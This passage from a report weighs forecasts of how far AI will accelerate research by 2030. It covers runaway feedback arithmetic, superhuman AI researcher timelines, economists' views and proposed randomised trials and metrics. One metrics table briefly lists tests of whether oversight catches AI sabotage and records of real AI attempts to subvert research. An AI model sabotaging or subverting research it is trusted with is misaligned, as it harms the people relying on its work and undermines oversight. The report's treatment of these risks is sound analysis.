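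With so few people, one changed answer can shift the median, so the half-point rise among the experts isn't meaningful. METR treats the results as only suggestive. AI could also make research more efficient with far less than a threefold acceleration lasting two years. Anthropic's estimated doubling over one year doesn't meet the study's definition, but it makes 8 percent look low.

### Who has been too slow, and who too fast?

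In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

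Careful forecasts can become outdated within months, as Cotra's did. In January 2026, she predicted that the best model's 50 percent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative. If the best models can now finish tasks that take a person a working week, the time horizon will end the year near the top of her range.

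Some forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the things they could measure. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July.

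These comparisons all concern what AI can do, and people have been less successful at predicting how much it helps. Experts expected AI to save a lot of time in METR's first trial, but it slowed the work down. Isomorphic Labs missed Demis Hassabis's first target date for human trials. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that research will speed up as soon as benchmark scores rise.

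### What if AI keeps speeding up AI research?

The boldest forecasts assume that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI sooner. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a simple version from Cotra. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace of AI research to roughly doubling it. At the doubled pace, the next year's worth of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The doubling after that takes three months, the next six weeks, and so on. The times add up to 12 months, after which progress would in theory be infinite. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and expects software to reach a limit eventually, though one very far beyond today's AI.

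The extrapolation depends on how large the last speed-up was and whether the next ones get harder. Suppose the last step multiplied the pace by *g*, and each further step of the same size takes *r* times as much progress as the one before. The next step then takes 12*r*/*g* months, the one after it 12(*r*/*g*)² months, and so on. If *r* is smaller than *g*, the total is

12*r*/(*g* − *r*) months.

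Cotra's version has *g* = 2 and *r* = 1. The table is based on METR's main estimate, the low and high figures that would not surprise METR, and the assumption that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Speed-up over the past year (*g*) | Each step as hard as the last (*r* = 1) | Each step 1.5 times as hard | Each step twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 40 months | No runaway | No runaway |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 months | No runaway |
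| 3 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

"No runaway" means the steps don't get shorter, although the pace still rises. With *g* = 2 and *r* = 2, for example, the pace doubles once a year. A runaway before the end of 2030 is therefore possible even with METR's low figure, but only if each further step is barely harder than the one before.

The calculation also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones assumes, a shortage of computing would soon stop the feedback loop. If most of Anthropic's speed-up came from a one-off improvement in training methods, there may be little feedback to extrapolate. Cotra's argument is a good reason to take a very fast acceleration seriously, but a weak basis for predicting when it would happen.

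### The AI Futures Project's new dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the project's forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 percent.

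They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, while extending its staff's estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The results are fairly close, but the methods aren't independent because they rely heavily on data from one company. METR's assessment of that company influenced the forecasters more than anything else.

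The project also has a computer model that simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, a figure they derive from METR's report. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

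Filtering the model this way is a problem because, less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When something so unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is too high, the new dates are too early.

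Other people have changed their forecasts since METR's report, though not all by as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people in every way) within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030, partly because AI improved so fast in fields where computers can check the answers.

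These people are not a representative panel, because they follow AI closely, read one another's work and are reacting to the same report. People who change their minds dramatically also attract more attention. For example, Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, is a news story about experts who think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

### Economists who expect much less

Many economists expect far smaller effects, even some who accept nearly everything the technologists say about AI itself. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They still consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest that 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable to expect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent. Moll and Imas argue that AI will affect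 growth with long and unpredictable delays, and point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

Epoch AI also calculates fairly modest gains. If AI doubled output in half of the tasks that people can do remotely, the economy would be 6 to 10 percent larger. Spread over five years, that would add 1 to 2 percentage points to annual growth.

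Like productivity statistics, however, growth forecasts are only indirect evidence about research, because an economist can expect both slow economic growth until 2030 and a large rise in research efficiency.

### Capability, bottlenecks or adoption?

In METR's pilot study, experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI progress mainly because they disagreed about AI's capabilities. Their median forecasts were 12 percentage points apart, but only 2.5 points apart when both groups assumed that AI could beat people at month-long projects. The best models of late 2026 can finish well-defined tasks of about a week, so AI hasn't clearly reached that level yet. If it does, the disagreement should mostly disappear.

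Experts and superforecasters in the same METR study also disagreed about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities for these events were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The gap persisted even when both groups assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters doubted that even very capable AI would change the physical world so quickly, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

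Kokotajlo also disagrees about capability with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's essay on broad automation. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that AI will surpass human experts in every field before 2029, after a burst of self-improvement, while Erdil gives about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But he also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

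Agrawal and colleagues, who assume that research will need human judgement for about another decade, also disagree with the AI Futures Project about capability. Benjamin Jones disagrees with it about bottlenecks. In mathematics and AI research, which involve little waiting, the size of the gain by 2030 depends mainly on how capable AI becomes. Bottlenecks matter more in drug development, because even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, only three years would remain for trials that often take longer.

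Slow adoption could hold back a field even if AI is capable enough and bottlenecks are weak. Epoch AI expects scientists to adopt AI fairly quickly, with reliability delaying them less and less. It also calculates that by 2030 there will be enough AI chips to give every remote worker in the world the equivalent of one powerful 2025-era chip, with about half of the total left for other uses. A shortage of computing is therefore unlikely to stop an ordinary laboratory from using AI. Habits may matter more. For example, many mathematicians still weren't using AI to check their proofs in 2025.

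## What measurements could settle the question by 2030?

Most disagreements between forecasters are about things that someone could measure by 2030. Benchmarks already track what AI can do, but there is much less data on the later steps, where a gain can still disappear.

| Step | What to measure | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a task | Success rate and cost on a field's own tasks, compared with an expert's | Evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI, with experts from the field |
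| Researchers use AI | Share of research hours that involve AI, by task | AI companies and national surveys |
| AI saves effort | Hours and money per task, including checking | Universities and evaluators, through randomised trials |
| Projects cost less | Full cost of each finished project | Funders and companies, from their accounts |
| The field makes more progress | Independently confirmed results per dollar | Funders, regulators and replication teams |

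Evidence about AI's ability is arriving fastest. In *Scientist World* (2026), a benchmark built from published papers, AI agents beat the published method in 84 percent of attempts to improve it and 74 percent of attempts to invent a new one. Data on use is also growing. RAND's *AI in research* describes a national survey that will track how British researchers use AI over time. But hardly anyone measures the last two steps.

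### Four requirements

A study should fix its measure of progress before it starts, so that researchers can't later choose whichever of papers, patents or citations happened to rise. It should also adjust that measure for quality, because AI may mainly add ordinary work. Kellogg School of Management's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health with more signs of AI writing led to more papers, but that most of the extra papers were not among the most cited.

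The study also has to count every input, including computing and checking. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, helped commission a comparison in which two researchers separately reviewed the evidence on the same topic, one of them using AI. *AI assisted vs human only evidence review* reports that the review with AI took 90.5 hours and the other took 117.75, a saving of 23 percent. Revisions took longer with AI (27 hours compared with 18.25), and leaving them out would have raised the apparent saving to 36 percent. The 23 percent figure doesn't include the price of the AI tools, and with only one researcher on each side, the difference may come from the researchers rather than the AI.

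AI companies could use their own records to estimate part of the effort scientists spend checking AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of requests. Such records miss any checking that scientists do elsewhere.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what would have happened without AI. Researchers in an OpenAI pilot could only estimate that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). Even with a comparison group, the result can mislead if people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Social scientists who already used coding agents posted 27 percent more papers than those who didn't, but in a randomised trial of Anthropic's coding agent, researchers given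 access posted only 3.5 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. The early users were probably more productive anyway.

Finally, a study should count finished results and allow time for other teams to test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science: Early Insights* that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A study that ended when researchers wrote down a hypothesis would count that backlog as progress. Blekhman notes that revising a paper for peer review can take years, so a study should include finished results whether or not a journal has published them.

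### Benchmarks built from a field's own tasks

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are convenient to grade. Jones proposes starting from an outcome, such as a new drug, and listing the tasks that people do to reach it. Researchers would then measure how well AI and people do each task, and at what cost.

AI's cost advantage at a task is its output per dollar divided by a person's. If $100 buys four correct data analyses from an AI and one from an expert, the advantage is 4. Researchers would estimate the automation share by counting the tasks on which the advantage is at least 1.

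Suppose a field has ten equally important tasks, and AI has advantages of 100, 16, 4 and 4 on four of them. The ordinary average is 31, but it gives too much weight to the task AI does best. With bottlenecks of the usual strength (θ = −1), the right average is

1/(mean of 1/√advantage)²,

which is 8.8. The field would then make 1.85 times as much progress per dollar as it would if people did everything. Using 31 instead would give 2.2.

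Researchers could measure the strength of the bottlenecks by giving some teams far more capacity on one task and seeing how much the whole project speeds up. If a project has two equally important tasks, increasing output on one tenfold raises total output 1.8-fold at θ = −1 and 3.2-fold at θ = 0. Doubling output on that task would raise the total 1.33-fold and 1.41-fold, respectively, a difference that is much harder to detect.

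Jones gives PaperBench as an example of a suitable benchmark. It has 8,316 separately graded tasks and records of how long AI and people took. But it covers only replication, so it doesn't test the ability to choose a research question.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), with Jones as a lead author, applies part of the idea to many fields. It divides research into 7,262 tasks in 34 disciplines and estimates that current AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of the hours in a new study, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If machines took over that share of human tasks at their present productivity, Jones's formula would give a gain of 1.2 to 1.5 times, assuming as before that machines start with half of tasks and a third of spending.

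*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports scenarios with larger gains in statistics and computer science: about 2 times with current AI, and up to 16 times if AI did everything except physical work. The study does not present these as forecasts. They depend on an AI's judgement of which tasks AI can do, whereas Jones proposes using measured performance and costs.

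### Tracking the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI research. Several concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research, because automation could weaken it. The table groups the metrics and gives the main suggestions for who should collect them.

| Subject | Metrics | Who would collect them |
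|---|---|---|
| Ability | Scores on AI research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Companies |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Companies or outside researchers |
| Staff reports | Productivity gains; AI's role in major decisions | Companies, with surveys designed by outsiders; governments for major decisions |
| Use of time | Hours spent on each activity, recorded by software | Companies, with software from outsiders |
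| Safety and oversight | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for harmful tendencies; defects in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research | Companies; governments for real attempts |
| Resources | Number and performance of researchers; division of computing between uses; computing's share of research spending | Companies; governments for computing; outsiders for estimates from public data |
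| Permissions | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Companies |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

The resource metrics would help show how much of the research budget goes on running AI, which METR's assessment of Anthropic left open. If computing makes up 80 percent of a company's research spending, and a quarter of that computing runs AI agents for its own researchers, then AI takes 20 percent of the budget. The earlier estimate of a 1.4-fold gain in progress per dollar assumed the same share. Records of how staff spend their time would also help check Anthropic's automation index, for which Claude did most of the rating.

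No single metric is enough to settle the question. Computing's share of spending can rise just because a company trains larger models, and companies may understate automation if they fear regulation. Most of the metrics also lag behind events. Automating the last human task could remove a bottleneck and speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### A study with early and late access

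The most useful new evidence would come from tracking whole research groups over several years. During 2027, a funder could recruit 620 groups, a third each from a computational field, a laboratory field and a field that mixes the two. The funder would randomly assign half of them to get generous AI access in January 2028 and the other half to wait until January 2030.

Early groups would get $50,000 a year in AI computing and technical help. Late groups would get the same amount to spend on any research cost except AI, and the two would swap in 2030. Because both would get the same extra money, the study would test whether AI produces more progress than other research spending. If an AI company donated the computing, the study should still count it at full price.

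The main outcome would be confirmed results per dollar in 2028 and 2029. Experts who don't know which groups had early access would rate the importance of every finished result, including useful negative ones. During 2030, independent teams would try to reproduce three randomly chosen results from each group. The study would reduce each half's total in proportion to the share of its tested results that couldn't be reproduced.

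The number of groups needed depends on how much their output varies. The margin of error in Anthropic's trial implies that researchers' output varied by roughly 70 percent of the average, after statistical adjustments. The table shows how many groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain, assuming that variation between groups is similar, that 70 percent of the tested results can be reproduced, and that a fifth of the groups drop out.

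| True gain from early access | Groups needed in total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 35% | 200 |
| 50% | 100 |

With 620 groups, the study could detect a gain of about 20 percent overall, or about 35 percent within one field.

The biggest risk is that late groups buy AI with their other money. If that gives them half the benefit, a measured gain of 20 percent would shrink to 10 percent, and the study would need four times as many groups. Forbidding them to use AI isn't realistic, because many would refuse to join, as developers did in METR's second trial. METR points out that assigning each person to one condition removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but makes it more likely that who joins will skew the results. Because late groups could still use AI, the study would measure the gain from generous access over ordinary access, which is probably smaller than the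 gain over no AI.

Late groups might also postpone projects that suit AI until 2030, which would make early access look better than it is. Comparing the late groups' output with earlier years would help detect this. Collaboration between early and late groups would make early access look worse than it is, so the study should assign groups that often work together as one unit. Early groups should get new models as they come out, because results based on a 2028 model would be out of date by 2030.

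The groups' extra money would come to $62 million over two years, and checking the results would add to that. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, already runs large randomised trials of its funding decisions through a unit with an initial budget of £10 million for 2024 to 2027. The unit would need partners or a bigger budget, although most of the $62 million would pay for research that a funder might support anyway. UKRI's *Metascience research grants*, funded jointly with the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, already invite studies of AI adoption and ways to measure scientific progress.

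### Two real studies of this kind

The closest completed study is Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the trial mentioned above. It began in March 2026 with 960 social scientists who did not regularly use coding agents. Of these, 400 were randomly chosen to get two months of free access to Claude Code, and the rest served as a control group.

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that after six months, researchers with access to the AI had started 14 percent more projects than those without it. They also produced 3.5 percent more papers, but the confidence interval ran from a 6.4 percent fall to a 14.5 percent rise. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good. The researchers reported their own output, and Anthropic supplied the AI and published the study.

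The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because free access increased AI use only a little. For example, 42 percent of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. If access turned one researcher in ten into an AI user, even a 35 percent gain for those researchers would raise the average by only 3.5 percent. Six months is also short for academic work, so some of the extra projects may still become papers.

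*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) describes a longer trial planned with economists. One group will get a specialised AI tool that comments on papers, and the control group will use general-purpose AI. The researchers raised the target from 128 participants to 504 and decided to give the control group the tool after 12 months. The trial will follow people for 24 months, so only the first year will allow a clean comparison between people with and without the tool. Because both groups use AI, the trial will measure the benefit of this tool over general-purpose AI, not the benefit of AI over no AI.

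### Indicators for particular fields

A funder of computational research could audit a random sample of its projects each year and pay other teams to reproduce them. Suppose 100 projects cost $200,000 each and the teams can reproduce 40, so the cost per reproduced result is $500,000. If AI then cuts the cost of a project to $160,000 but the teams can reproduce only 35, projects are 20 percent cheaper, but the cost per reproduced result falls only 9 percent, to $457,000. There is no standard baseline, so the first audit should cover projects from 2024 and 2025, before the best current agents existed.

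**Drug development.** The baseline success rate in Phase 2 is 29 to 40 percent, depending on the source. In the earlier drug example, raising it from 40 to 60 percent would give 1.3 times as many approved drugs per dollar, or 1.5 times as many if AI also halved the cost of the work before human trials. At least 50 AI-discovered drugs should complete Phase 2 before anyone draws a conclusion. Analysts should compare each one with ordinary drugs for similar diseases and equally familiar targets, since choosing easy targets could raise the success rate just as much.

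**Materials science.** Laboratories could record when someone proposes a material and when a second laboratory makes it and confirms its structure. The second laboratory matters because the A-Lab's software misidentified many of its products. The audit should also include the time and money spent on proposals that fail. Otherwise a laboratory could look fast by reporting only its quick successes. Here too, the baseline would have to come from laboratories' past records.

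### Which readings would favour which answer?

The thresholds below are the author's proposal, not an established standard. A large gain means at least 1.5 times as much progress per dollar as the same research would make without AI, a modest gain means 1.1 to 1.5 times, and anything less counts as no gain. The thresholds for the automation share come from Jones's formula, assuming machines stay as productive as they are now. The early-access study would have a margin of error of about 15 percent, so a final result between 1.05 and 1.15 would leave the question open.

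Measurements from drug development and other product testing should count for more than those from AI research, because most R&D money goes to development. The early-access study is the strongest single test in the table, because comparisons with past years need adjusting for inflation and for problems getting harder.

| Date and indicator | Baseline | Large gain | Modest gain | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
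| End of 2028: share of human research tasks that AI does at lower full cost | No measured figure yet | 55% or more | 14 to 55% | Under 14% |
| End of 2028: cost per finished result in the early-access study | Late groups | At least 33% lower | 10 to 33% lower | Less than 10% lower |
| End of 2030: confirmed results per dollar in the early-access study | Late groups = 1 | 1.5 or more | 1.15 to 1.5 | 1.05 or less |
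| End of 2030: cost per reproduced result in computational fields | Projects from 2024 and 2025 | At least 33% lower | 10 to 33% lower | Less than 10% lower |
| End of 2030: Phase 2 success of at least 50 AI-discovered drugs | 29 to 40% | 60% or more, with costs before trials halved | 46% or more, without that saving | Under 46%, with no saving before trials |
| End of 2030: time and cost from hypothesis to confirmed material | Past laboratory records | Both at least 33% lower | Both 10 to 33% lower | Cost less than 10% lower |
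| End of 2030: progress per dollar at AI companies, after paying for AI | Same research without AI = 1 | 1.5 or more | 1.1 to 1.5 | Under 1.1 |
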